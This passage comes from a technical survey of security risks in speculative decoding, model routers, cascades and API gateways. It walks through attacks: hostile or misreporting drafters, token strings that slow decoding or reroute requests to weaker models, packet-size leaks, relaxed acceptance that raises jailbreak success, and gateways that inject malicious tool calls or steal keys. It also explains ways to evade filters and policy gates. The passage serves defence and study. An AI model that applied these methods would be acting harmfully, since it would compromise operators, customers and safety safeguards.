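Each of these checks relies on the target model, the code that computes q, the sampler and the random number generator. The verifier must also work on its own copy of the proposals. After a rejection, the system must delete the discarded tokens' keys and values from the KV cache, or they would influence later tokens. Customers of a hosted service also rely on the provider to run the check at all.

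### Influence through rounding errors

The proof treats q as a fixed set of numbers, but hardware rounds its results, and the rounding depends on how the hardware arranges the computation. Chen and colleagues therefore claimed exactness only "within hardware numerics". They noted that two greedy replies can diverge completely after rounding changes a single token.

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Adversarial Speculative Reasoning Improves Long Horizon Agents* by repeating the target-model pass on identical inputs. The first position in a block was as precise as ordinary decoding, but the noise grew by about 4% of its initial level with each later position. In the model GLM-5.3, the share of tokens whose probability shifted by a factor of more than seven rose from 3.2% at the first position to 6.2% at the eighth.

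The drafter influences where in a block a token is computed, because each rejection starts a new block. Luo and colleagues retrained only the drafter, so that at important decisions it proposed the option the target model should avoid. The target model would then reject the proposal, make the decision itself, and start a new, precise block. On a benchmark of long programming tasks, the success rate rose from 60.6% to 67.6% for GLM-5.3 and from 67.8% to 71.8% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

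If these gains hold up, a supposedly neutral drafter can noticeably change what an agent achieves, and a hostile one might be able to lower its success rate. Luo and colleagues did not test a hostile drafter. Their evidence for the mechanism is weaker than their evidence for the main result. Extreme deviations were 16% more common 51 to 70 turns after text written through speculative decoding, but the confidence interval ran from 2% less common to 36% more common.

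The repairs for a drafter that misreports p do not remove this influence, because they use the same noisy q. Arithmetic that gives identical results at every position would remove it. Even without such arithmetic, the drafter cannot use the noise to choose a particular token, so the noise gives it far less influence than misreporting p does.

### Drafters that share the target's process

All of these checks are reliable only if the drafter cannot tamper with the verifier. A small separate model can run in its own process, but many of the fastest drafters can't easily be separated from the target model. Medusa, Hydra and the EAGLE family add small prediction modules to the target model and draft from its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. EAGLE-3 uses hidden states from early, middle and late layers.

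Such a drafter normally runs in the same process as the target model, so if the supplier delivers code as well as weights, that code is in the TCB. Moving the drafter to another process would mean copying hidden states out of the target's process in every round.

Prompt lookup decoding (PLD) has no draft model. It searches the input for text that matches the latest tokens and proposes the tokens that followed the match. The program is short, and an operator can write and inspect it without relying on a supplier. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) reports that PLD made decoding 1.5 to 2 times faster in tests, compared with 3.4 to 3.6 times for EAGLE-3.

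### Slowdowns

Even with exact verification, the draft model can affect decoding speed. Leviathan and colleagues showed that speculative decoding never needs more sequential target-model passes than ordinary decoding, because each pass yields at least one token. But rejected proposals waste drafting time and target-model computation.

Suppose the drafter proposes five tokens per round and takes 5% as long per token as the target model. A round then takes 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 times as long as an ordinary pass. If the verifier accepts each proposal with probability 0.8, Leviathan and colleagues' formula gives an average of (1 − 0.8⁶)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.7 tokens per round, so decoding is about three times faster than without a drafter. A hostile drafter can reduce this to one token per round. Decoding then takes only 25% longer than without a drafter, but 3.7 times as long as the operator planned,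 and the target model scores six positions for every token it delivers. These figures assume a time limit on the drafter's replies.

Outsiders can cause similar slowdowns even when the drafter is honest. They use an optimisation program to choose a short string of odd-looking tokens intended to make the drafter and the target model disagree, then add it to a prompt or document. Jones and colleagues tested such attacks, as did Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Mistletoe* and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*.

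| Attack | Added text | Example of the slowdown | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 20 tokens, the same for every input of a task | Speed-up from EAGLE-3 on news summaries fell from 3.40 to 1.42 times | Summary quality score fell from 24.2 to 9.7 |
| Sun and colleagues (Mistletoe) | 20 tokens | Speed-up from EAGLE-3 on maths problems fell from 5.47 to 1.83 times | Answers became much less natural by a standard measure (perplexity rose from 2.5 to 49.2) |
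| Wang and colleagues | 5 tokens, the same for every input | Time per maths answer rose from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds | Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.2% |

Jones and colleagues tested seven drafting methods with the target model Vicuna-13B. Under greedy decoding, their stronger attack cut the speed-up by 12% on programming, 18% on maths and 37% on summaries. In the worst case, the target model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. With random sampling, some attacked systems ran slower than they would have without a drafter. EAGLE-3's speed-up on summaries, for example, fell from 2.78× to 0.96×.

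The three papers disagree about whether an attacker can do this unnoticed. Sun and colleagues describe Mistletoe as stealthy, but its effect on perplexity suggests otherwise. When Jones and colleagues penalised changes to the target model's answers, most configurations regained 70–93% of their lost accuracy but gave up 66–95% of the reduction in tokens per pass. They concluded that most of the slowdown came from changing what the target model wrote. Wang and colleagues' result on maths is the best evidence for a stealthy attack. On programming tasks, though, the same five tokens lowered the share of correct programs from 83% to 68%. They raised the time per task by 142%, but more than half of the extra time came from longer outputs.

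Some of the speeds reported in Mistletoe are also hard to explain. Before the attack, the drafting method Medusa ran 3.26 times faster than ordinary decoding while producing only 2.48 tokens per target-model pass. A pass with drafts should take at least as long as one without, so a fair comparison should give a speed-up of at most 2.48. Tokens per pass is a safer measure. The attack reduced it by 27–29% on average, whereas the reported speed-ups fell by about half.

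All three attacks required full access to the target model during the search for tokens. The strings that Jones and colleagues found often worked with other drafters, but the stronger attack transferred poorly to another target model. The attacks are therefore most practical against services that run well-known open models. Jones and colleagues tested one request at a time, whereas busy services process many together. Drafting saves less time when requests are processed together, so an attacker can remove less of the speedup, but the wasted work could also slow down other users.

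Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the acceptance rate and switching to the target model alone when the rate drops sharply. This limits the damage to roughly losing the speed-up. An operator who needs guaranteed response times still has to have enough hardware to meet them without a drafter. Otherwise, the drafter remains in the TCB for availability.

The acceptance rate can also reveal problems in the target model. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. When a backdoor activates, the target model departs from its usual behaviour but a clean drafter does not, so the acceptance rate usually falls. The paper proves that an attacker can hide the fall only by weakening the backdoor. The method worked on four types of backdoor in three model families. However, an alarm does not identify its cause,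 and one of the slowdown attacks could presumably trigger it too.

Using the drafter as a detector puts it back in the TCB for this purpose. If an attacker has trained the same backdoor into the drafter, the two models may keep agreeing when the trigger appears. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using a small public drafter whose hash the operator checks, and keeping it separate from updates to the target model.

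### Leaks through packet sizes

The drafter reads the same prompts as the target model, so it must have no network access in case it is hostile. Even an honest drafter can leak information through the size of network packets. Many chatbots send each group of tokens as soon as it is ready, so a round with five accepted tokens produces a larger packet than a round with none, and encryption doesn't hide the difference. Anyone watching the connection can therefore estimate how many proposals the target model accepted in each round, which depends on the question and the answer.

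*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) simulates an eavesdropper trying to learn which of 50 medical questions a patient has asked a chatbot. The eavesdropper first asks the chatbot each question up to 30 times and trains a classifier on the patterns. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Drafting method | Source of the proposals | Accuracy with less random replies (temperature 0.3) | Accuracy with more random replies (temperature 1.0) |
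|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A small separate model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences generated earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The target model's hidden states | 77.6% | 24% |

The EAGLE test used a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. The classifier's accuracy was at most 14.4% when it used the time between packets instead of their size, and 6.4% under simulated heavy load.

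The attack is easier when the eavesdropper knows all 50 questions in advance. When Wei and colleagues reworded the patients' questions, the best accuracies for REST, BiLD and LADE fell to between 19% and 40%. In another test, the eavesdropper trained only on a list of common diseases and tried to name one with symptoms similar to the patient's. This succeeded 23–36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. That is still a serious leak for a medical service, but it is weak evidence of how much a general chatbot would leak, because people can ask it anything.

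REST also exposes its store of conversations to ordinary users. If several tokens arrive together, the accepted proposals among them must have come from the store. Wei and colleagues asked for text likely to match the store and recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. They recommend filling such stores only with public or anonymised text.

Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to that of random guessing. It also made the token data 230 times larger, but a reply of 500 packets would still be about half a megabyte. Padding each packet with up to 48 random bytes added less data and protected BiLD and LADE almost completely, but the eavesdropper still identified 27–34% of REST questions. Sending tokens only once every 20 rounds reduced accuracy to 9–11% for LADE and BiLD and 52% for REST, and made the text appear in bursts.

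A hostile drafter could deliberately send signals through the same channel by making good or bad proposals to control how many tokens each round yields. With five proposals, a round yields between one and six tokens, so the count can carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and less in practice because the drafter cannot fully control what the target model accepts. Padding does not hide signals sent by delaying proposals, so the system would also have to send its packets at fixed times.

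## Draft models when acceptance is relaxed

The exact acceptance rule often rejects a token whose probability under the target model is almost as high as that of the top token. Some operators loosen the rule so that more draft tokens pass, which speeds up generation. This is called lossy speculative decoding.

When the acceptance rule is relaxed, the reply depends partly on which tokens the drafter favours. Many drafters refuse harmful requests much less reliably than the target model does, so even a drafter that nobody has tampered with can lead the system to answer a request that the target model alone would refuse. Relaxed verification therefore puts the drafter back in the TCB for safety behaviour.

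### Relaxed acceptance in practice

NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* describes a long series of optimisations to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The last, relaxed acceptance, raised the speed from 340 to 368 tokens per second. The verifier accepts a proposed token if it is among the target model's ten most likely tokens and its probability is close enough to the top token's. It does this only while the model is "thinking" and verifies the final answer strictly. Accuracy on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. Scores on several smaller benchmarks rose, and none of the benchmarks tested safety.

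NVIDIA's two descriptions of "close enough" differ. The first allows a token's probability to be up to 0.6 below the highest one. NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding* applies the limit to the difference between their logarithms. If the most likely token has probability 0.5, a token with probability 0.01 could pass under the first definition, but the second requires at least 0.27.

It is also hard to tell which rule other software applies. According to SGLang's *Speculative decoding*, the acceptance thresholds default to 1.0, and lower values accept more proposals. AMD's *Accelerating DeepSeek-V3 inference using multi-token prediction in SGLang* sets one of them to 0.001 without mentioning any effect on the replies. Modular's *Speculative decoding* says outputs are unchanged, but the default for some drafters is "typical acceptance", a name used elsewhere for a relaxed rule. Zhang and colleagues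 list vLLM among the systems that support relaxed verification, but vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* describes its verification as lossless apart from rounding errors.

### Three relaxed rules

Zhang and colleagues compared six relaxed methods. Three of them show how much the rules differ (q is the target model's probability and p the drafter's):

- LossySD accepts a token x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x) + ε), where the operator chooses ε. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in the same way as the exact method.
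- MARS accepts the target model's first choice. It also accepts the second choice if that token's raw score, divided by the first choice's score, exceeds a threshold.
- FSD measures how far the whole distributions q and p differ. If the difference is below a threshold, it accepts whatever token the drafter proposed.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful. The target model would begin its reply with "Sure" 2% of the time and otherwise refuse, while the drafter would begin with "Sure" 90% of the time. With ε = 0.1, LossySD accepts a drafted "Sure" with probability 0.02/0.9 + 0.1 ≈ 0.122, so the reply begins with "Sure" about 11% of the time (0.9 × 0.122).

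LossySD raises a token's probability by at most ε × p(x) and moves at most ε of the total probability between tokens. This limits the absolute shift but not the relative one, so a token that the target model would almost never choose can appear with a probability of up to ε.

A multiplicative rule protects better against rare tokens. Leviathan and colleagues' original paper included one that accepts x with probability min(1, q(x)/(ℓp(x))), where ℓ is between 0 and 1. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that this rule caps each token's probability at q(x)/ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, "Sure" would appear at most 4% of the time. In its tests on the programming benchmark MBPP+, variants with this cap solved 75–76% of problems, compared with 50–66% for variants without it.

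*Hibana* (2026) also caps each token's probability at e^s × q(x), and relaxes the rule only for the target model's top two tokens when their scores are close. In this example, "Sure" would not qualify and would stay at 2%. With s = 0.5, the verifier accepted 26–43% more tokens per pass, with no clear loss of accuracy. *CASCADE* (2026), an image-generation method, instead limits the total shift in each verification step to a fixed amount.

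MARS limits the drafter to the target model's top two tokens but may let it choose freely between them. In the earlier delivery example, the target model alone would always write Monday under greedy decoding. If the threshold admits its second choice, Tuesday, a drafter that prefers Tuesday changes the reply every time. The threshold applies to the ratio of the two tokens' scores, which does not determine the ratio of their probabilities. With scores of 20 and 19, the second choice is 37% as likely as the first. Scores of 40 and 38 have the same ratio, but the second choice is only 14% as likely.

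The bounds for LossySD and the multiplicative rule assume that the drafter samples its proposals from the probabilities it reports. If it misreports them, the attacks on exact verification work here too.

### How small shifts add up

A limit on how far each token's distribution can shift gives much weaker protection for a whole reply. If at most ε of the probability moves at each token, the distribution of replies with T tokens can shift by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.05, the maximum shift is 64% after 20 tokens and 99.4% after 100.

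Multiplicative caps compound as well. If each token can become up to e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely, a particular 28-token text can become up to e^14, or about 1.2 million, times as likely. The cap then offers no protection against a harmful text that the target model would write once in a million attempts. These are worst cases, and the actual shift is much smaller when the two models mostly agree.

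### Effects on attacks and ordinary tasks

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues paired Qwen3-0.6B as drafter with Qwen3-8B as target, and Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B. The drafter proposed five tokens per round, and decoding was greedy. The tests included:

- 200 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests that it should refuse.
- 200 prompt injections.
- 164 programming problems from HumanEval.
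- 200 school maths problems from GSM8K.

For the attacks, the score was the share that failed, as judged by the model GPT-4o-mini. To compare different tests, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of the target model's advantage over the drafter the system retained:

retention = (system's score − drafter's score) / (target's score − drafter's score).

A retention of 1 means the system scored as well as the target model, and 0 means it did no better than the drafter. The table gives averages over the six relaxed methods, each run at settings from cautious to aggressive. Speed-ups are relative to the target model alone.

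| Models and test | Retention, exact rule | Retention, relaxed rules | Speed-up, exact rule | Speed-up, relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, jailbreaks | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.54 |
| Qwen, prompt injections | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| Qwen, programming | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Qwen, maths | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| Llama, jailbreaks | 0.91 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 1.74 |
| Llama, prompt injections | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
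| Llama, programming | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Llama, maths | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 1.85 |

The raw success rate of jailbreaks was 10.5% against Qwen's target model alone and about 26% with relaxed decoding. For Llama, the rates were 8.5% and 34%. Prompt injections succeeded about twice as often with relaxed decoding as against the target model alone. Maths accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points.

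The results for the exact rule show how noisy these measurements are. With greedy decoding, exact verification should reproduce the target model's replies, so every retention should be 1, apart from rounding effects. Llama's retention of 0.91 on jailbreaks means about 15 more of the 200 attacks succeeded.

Rounding alone probably does not explain this. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 2,859 pairs of replies, one written with a drafter and one without. Rounding made the replies differ in 267 pairs, but only 10 of those differences changed the verdict of a simple safety classifier. Those tests used smaller models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, inconsistent verdicts from GPT-4o-mini may have added to the noise.

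Even compared with the exact rule, relaxed decoding lowered retention by 0.22–0.24 on attacks and by 0.06–0.12 on ordinary tasks. The difference is larger than the noise and appears in both model families. Safety often began to decline when the verifier accepted about 30% of proposals, while several methods kept their programming and maths scores until it accepted about 70%. An operator who tested only programming and maths could therefore miss the decline in safety.

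However, the ordinary tasks may have been too easy to show the full loss in accuracy. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compared the relaxed method SpecCascade with a fair exact baseline and found a loss of 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K but 6.7 on the harder competition problems in AIME.

On average, relaxation made programming and maths only 0–7% faster than exact verification, but it sped up replies to attacks much more. Exact verification is slow on attacks because the drafter would comply and the target model keeps rejecting its proposals. Relaxation saves time by accepting some of them.

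Retention also depends on the method. With Qwen, retention on jailbreaks was 0.99 for MARS and 0.57 for SpecCascade, though the two were about equally fast on ordinary tasks. With Llama, retention for MARS was lower, at 0.82. These averages do not reliably rank the methods because their settings differ.

### Why the first tokens matter most

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on how much relaxation can change an average test score. To calculate it, they multiply the shift in token probabilities at each position in the reply by that position's sensitivity, then add up the products. A position's sensitivity is the most that the choice of token there can change the expected final score if the target model writes the rest.

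Sensitivity at a position was estimated by trying several likely tokens there, having the target model complete the reply several times for each, and comparing the average scores. For attacks, sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens. A reply that begins with "Sure" usually complies, while one that begins with "I can't" usually refuses. For programming and maths, sensitivity was spread more evenly, since a mistake in any step can make the answer wrong.

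The probabilities also shifted most at the start. Relaxation therefore harms safety mostly in a small part of the reply, where stricter checking adds little time.

### Stricter checks at the start

Zhang and colleagues' fix, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of a reply and the relaxed rule to the rest. They also tried moving gradually from one rule to the other, but this slowed decoding and improved safety little or not at all.

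Setting L = 1 raised average retention on jailbreaks by 0.27 for Qwen but only 0.04 for Llama. Setting L = 4 raised it by 0.32 for Llama, returning it to the target model's level. On prompt injections, L = 4 raised retention by 0.21 for Qwen and 0.14 for Llama, but Llama still did worse than with the exact rule throughout.

Zhang and colleagues report that SecureSD reduces attack success by up to 92.4% while keeping 99.8% of the speed-up and 98.4% of performance on ordinary tasks. With L = 1, the average retentions imply smaller reductions in jailbreak success, from 26% to 7% for Qwen and from 34% to 31% for Llama. With L = 4, Llama's rate would fall to about 8%.

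Some of these averages are questionable. The 7% for Qwen is better than the target model's own 10.5%. For SpecCascade with Qwen, adding the reported gain to the original average implies that 101% of jailbreaks failed. The figures before and after the repair may therefore cover different settings.

The repair reduced average speed-ups only slightly in the main tests, by at most 0.03 for L = 4 and 0.05 for L = 8. The reduction was sometimes greater with larger target models. With Qwen3-32B, L = 1 reduced the speed-up on jailbreaks from 1.99 to 1.75.

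An attacker who knows about SecureSD can try to delay the harmful part of a reply. Zhang and colleagues tested this with L = 12, using 200 prompt injections that made the model repeat the original question first. For Qwen, 41.5% of the attacks failed without SecureSD and 60.5% with it, close to the target model's 62.5%. They suggest that once the early tokens follow the target model, the drafter's later proposals fit the reply less well and the verifier rejects more of them. The paper's reviewers considered this a good first step but found the evaluation of such attacks limited.

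The repair has also not been tested with NVIDIA's arrangement, which relaxes acceptance during the thinking phase and checks the answer strictly. If the model decides whether to comply while it is thinking, strict checking may begin too late.

### Malicious drafters

All the drafters in Zhang and colleagues' study were ordinary small models. The simulated attackers could only send prompts and read replies, and did not control the drafter.

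Kadadekar tested a drafter trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused only 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original drafter. When it was paired with an unmodified target model under greedy decoding, all 4,006 replies were identical to those produced with the original drafter. Kadadekar describes one of the two acceptance settings as relaxed, but according to vLLM's documentation, its verifier strictly follows the exact algorithm. The experiment is therefore good evidence about exact verification, but it does not show what a malicious drafter could do under a relaxed rule.

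SecureSD would probably not stop such a drafter, because the drafter could behave normally for the first L tokens and interfere later. Suppose an agent is writing a payment instruction under LossySD with ε = 0.1. The drafter proposes a wrong digit in the account number and correctly reports that it proposed that digit with probability 1. Even if the target model gives the digit almost no probability, the verifier accepts it about 10% of the time.

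## Routers and API gateways

A model-selection router influences an answer only once, by choosing which model writes it, whereas a drafter influences the answer token by token. Many papers also use "router" to mean an API gateway. A hostile model-selection router can only pick the wrong model from a list, but a hostile gateway can read everything that passes through it and replace any reply.

### What a hostile model-selection router can do

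Suppose the online shop's router outputs only the name of a model. Trusted code checks that the name is in the pool of approved models, then sends that model the customer's original request. This check is exact, so every answer comes from a model in the pool, whatever the router does.

Any property shared by every model in the pool holds even if the router is hostile. If all the models run on the organization's own servers, no request leaves those servers. If trusted code puts every model's answers through the same filter, the router cannot bypass it. Properties that only some of the models have are not guaranteed, because the router can send hard questions to the weakest model, easy ones to the most expensive, and harmful ones to the model most likely to comply.

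The result can even be worse than using the weakest model for everything. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly but make their mistakes on different questions. A router that can predict these mistakes can send each of those questions to the model that will get it wrong, so only 80% of the answers are correct.

The router also reads the requests. Even without network access, it can leak information from them through its choice of model if an accomplice can recognise the model by the style, speed or price of its answers. With four models, each choice can carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A trusted counter can limit the bill by capping the number of requests that reach the expensive model, but a hostile router can still use up the allowance on trivial questions.

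### Steering an honest router

An outsider who controls only the text of a request can also mislead a router that nobody has tampered with. Most routers that researchers have studied choose between two models. They score each request for difficulty and send it to the stronger, more expensive model if the score reaches a threshold.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, searched for short strings of tokens that raise this score. The search starts with a row of exclamation marks. At each step it tries 32 random tokens at one random position and keeps the string with the highest score. It stops after 100 steps, or sooner if the score stops improving. Finding a string takes 6 to 31 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the router, and the attacker can then put the string in front of any request.

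The four open-source routers in the study normally sent 43–81% of test requests to the strong model. Adding a string to the requests raised this to 88–100%. The string affected the routers much more than the models, which mostly still answered the question. On school maths problems, where the strong model was much better than the weak one, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. A customer could use this trick to get the expensive model at the cheap model's price, and a rival could use it to run up the operator's costs.

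These attackers could see the scores of the router they were attacking. When Shafran and colleagues developed the strings on one router and used them on another, they still moved 16–82% of the multiple-choice questions that the target router would have given to the weak model. They also tried the strings on three commercial services, in about November 2024:

- Unify sent 79–91% of the requests meant for the weak model to the strong one, and the total cost rose about 1.7 times.
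- NotDiamond did so for only 15–21%, but it already sent 82% of unmodified requests to the strong model.
- OpenRouter moved every request from Llama-3-70b to the more expensive GPT-4o for 9 of the 40 strings, which raised the cost more than eightfold. The other 31 strings had no effect.

A filter that rejects text with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model, can catch these strings, but an attacker can evade it by computing perplexity too. The original strings had very high perplexity. For one router, a threshold of 55 caught 97% of the modified requests and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to also favour strings with about the same perplexity as a normal request. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the requests carrying the new string, and the new strings steered the routers about as well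 as the old ones.

### Losing the strongest model's safeguards

Steering requests towards the weak model is harder, because odd tokens tend to make a request look more difficult, but it is also more dangerous. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. The 250 harmful prompts were 50 questions, each asked directly and through four jailbreak methods. GPT-4o alone gave a harmful answer to 10.4% of the prompts, and Mixtral alone to 76%.

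The table combines results from both studies. The last column gives the most effective attack that the RerouteGuard study tried on each router.

| How the router scores a request | Requests moved from weak to strong model (Shafran and colleagues) | Harmful answers, no attack on the router | Harmful answers, router under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares it with similar past requests | 90–100% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
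| Matrix factorisation (predicts each model's quality from learned lists of numbers) | 78–100% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 100% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73–95% | 40.4% | 50.8% |

Without any attack, sending half of the prompts to Mixtral raised the share of harmful answers from 10.4% to between 40% and 45%. On all four routers, this increase was larger than the further increase caused by the attack. The difference was small on the matrix-factorisation router, where the attack brought the share close to Mixtral's own 76%. A hostile router could raise the share to at least 76%, and to as much as 86.4% if the two models failed on entirely different prompts.

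The effect of plain-language instructions seems to vary between routers. Shafran and colleagues found that adding "Treat the following query as complex" worked poorly on their routers, which are trained scorers. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe a reported attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 router in which users put "Respond quickly" before a harmful question and reached a faster model with weaker safeguards.

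The same study describes a detector trained to block suspicious requests before they reach the router. The detector compares each new request with several known normal ones and decides by majority vote whether it belongs with them. It caught more than 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. The check is statistical, and an attacker who can query the detector could search for attacks that also evade it, as Shafran and colleagues did with a perplexity check.

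*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) instead recommends basing the choice of model on information that the application controls, such as the declared type of task, the customer's account tier and a fixed list of safety rules. The shop could send every request that might change an order to its strongest model and every question about opening hours to a cheap one. Customers' wording would then have no effect on the choice, but the shop would give up the savings from judging each request separately. The guide also warns against retraining a router on its own past decisions, because an attacker could send many requests designed to bias the next version.

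Fixed rules do not help if the router is hostile. To take the router out of the TCB for safety, the operator has to make sure every model in the pool meets the required standard, or put the same trusted safeguards around all of them.

### Cascades

A cascade sends a request to a cheap model first, and a decision module checks the answer to determine whether to call a stronger, more expensive model. The cheap model is the untrusted component, and the strong model is the fallback.

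In practice the check is usually weak. Some cascades use the cheap model's own confidence, such as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. This breaks the rule that a check must use only trusted inputs, because a hostile cheap model can report high confidence in any answer. Others use a small language model as the decision module, which can judge only whether an answer looks plausible.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, derived a formula for the resulting loss. With two models, the cascade's error rate exceeds the strong model's by

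P(accept) × [P(cheap model wrong | accept) − P(strong model wrong | accept)].

P(accept) is the share of requests for which the decision module accepts the cheap model's answer, and the other two probabilities apply only to those requests. Suppose the module accepts 70% of the cheap model's answers, 6% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the strong model would have been wrong on 2% of the same requests. The cascade's error rate is then 0.7 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 2.8 percentage points higher than the strong model's. With a sound check, no accepted answer would be wrong, so the cascade could never do worse than the strong model.

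An attacker can increase the loss by making the cheap model wrong more often or by getting the decision module to accept more of its mistakes. Sun, Chen and Li did both by adding text to the end of a request. Their search alternates between updating tokens that cause a wrong answer and updating tokens that make the module more likely to accept it. When updating the second group, the search favors tokens that keep the answer wrong, since these changes could otherwise correct it.

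In tests of 33 cascades on nine datasets, attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised token costs by up to 148.9% or increased jailbreak success by up to 81.4%. These maximums come from attacks with different aims, so they do not describe a typical cascade.

Wrong rejections cost money but do not make answers worse. In *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker seeks rejections to get a better model at the provider's expense. The attack targets models that answer questions about images. It adds a specially designed 16-pixel border around the image, which spreads the cheap model's probability over more tokens while keeping their ranking roughly the same. The attacker needs access to the cheap model or a close relative, but does not need to know which confidence measure the cascade uses.

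On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, the average probability that the small Gemma model gave to its answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. The picture inside the border stays legible, so the strong model can still answer the question. The operator therefore needs either enough capacity to run the strong model on every request or a limit on how often each customer can reach it.

The correctness of a cascade's answers depends on the decision module, the information the module uses, and the strong model. If the module can only judge whether an answer is plausible, the TCB also includes the cheap model. The cheap model can stay outside the TCB for tasks with a sound check, such as writing proofs for Lean's kernel to verify.

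### Gateways that read and change traffic

Customers use API gateways to reach many providers with one account and one key, to switch providers when one fails, or to get access from countries that a provider does not serve. The customer's connection is encrypted with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic, but it ends at the gateway, which opens another encrypted connection to the provider. Between the two connections, the gateway holds the prompts, replies and tool calls in plain text, including any passwords or keys they contain.

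A list of approved models does not limit what a hostile gateway can return. The gateway can write the reply itself, and if the customer is running a coding agent, that reply can contain a command for the customer's computer. For example, the gateway can alter a command that installs the Python package "requests" so that it installs "reqeusts", a malicious package with a similar name. The altered tool call has the correct format, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

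Gateways often form chains. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, repeats an example in which a reseller buys access from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which passes requests to the company running the model. The customer chooses only the reseller. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that one compromised gateway can change a tool call without the others detecting it.

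In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They bought access to 28 gateways from online marketplaces and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call the gateway returned, and watched for suspicious activity.

| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
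|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used planted Amazon cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted key | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine gateways that inserted code tried to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking its user. Other gateways may have had triggers that the tests never set off, and some may have copied credentials without using them, so the true numbers could be higher.

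About 2% of the gateways inserted code, but this figure is weak evidence about established companies. According to Crosley, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out gateways that serve large organisations.

A gateway with an honest operator can also expose its customers if it buys access from somebody else. Liu, Shou and colleagues set up poorly secured gateways as decoys, and other operators began sending their customers' traffic through them. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, including 99 credentials in 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Attackers can also break into an honest operator's gateway software. A gateway that pools its customers' requests in one provider account may let those customers share a cache.

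### What the customer's own checks can catch

The customer sees only the reply that the gateway delivers, so they can check it for dangerous commands but cannot compare those commands with what the model wrote. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested three customer-side defences on artificial examples, and Crosley gives the detailed results.

A policy gate blocks a command if it downloads from a website or installs a package that is not on an approved list. It stopped every malicious example and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, either by hosting the malicious program on an approved website or by first placing a script on the computer and later running it with a harmless-looking command. The gate verifies that a source is on the list, but not that the command came from the model, which is what the customer needs to know.

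Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89% of simple changes but only about half of the swapped packages and half of the attacks that waited for a trigger, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of simple changes and almost no swapped packages. The third defence is a log of all requests and replies, which helps the customer work out afterwards what a gateway saw or changed but does not stop attacks.

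Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, followed the altered replies through to the commands that agents ran. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, which stole data, installed harmful packages, ran hostile programs or introduced bugs. An experimental gateway inserted them into three real programming tasks, which made 1,200 runs for each arrangement. It did this in four ways:

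- It replaced the model's reply with the malicious call.
- It added the malicious call to the model's reply.
- It inserted the call and had a language model rewrite the accompanying explanation to match.
- It generated a new reply by mixing the token probabilities from two versions of the prompt, one of which contained the malicious call.

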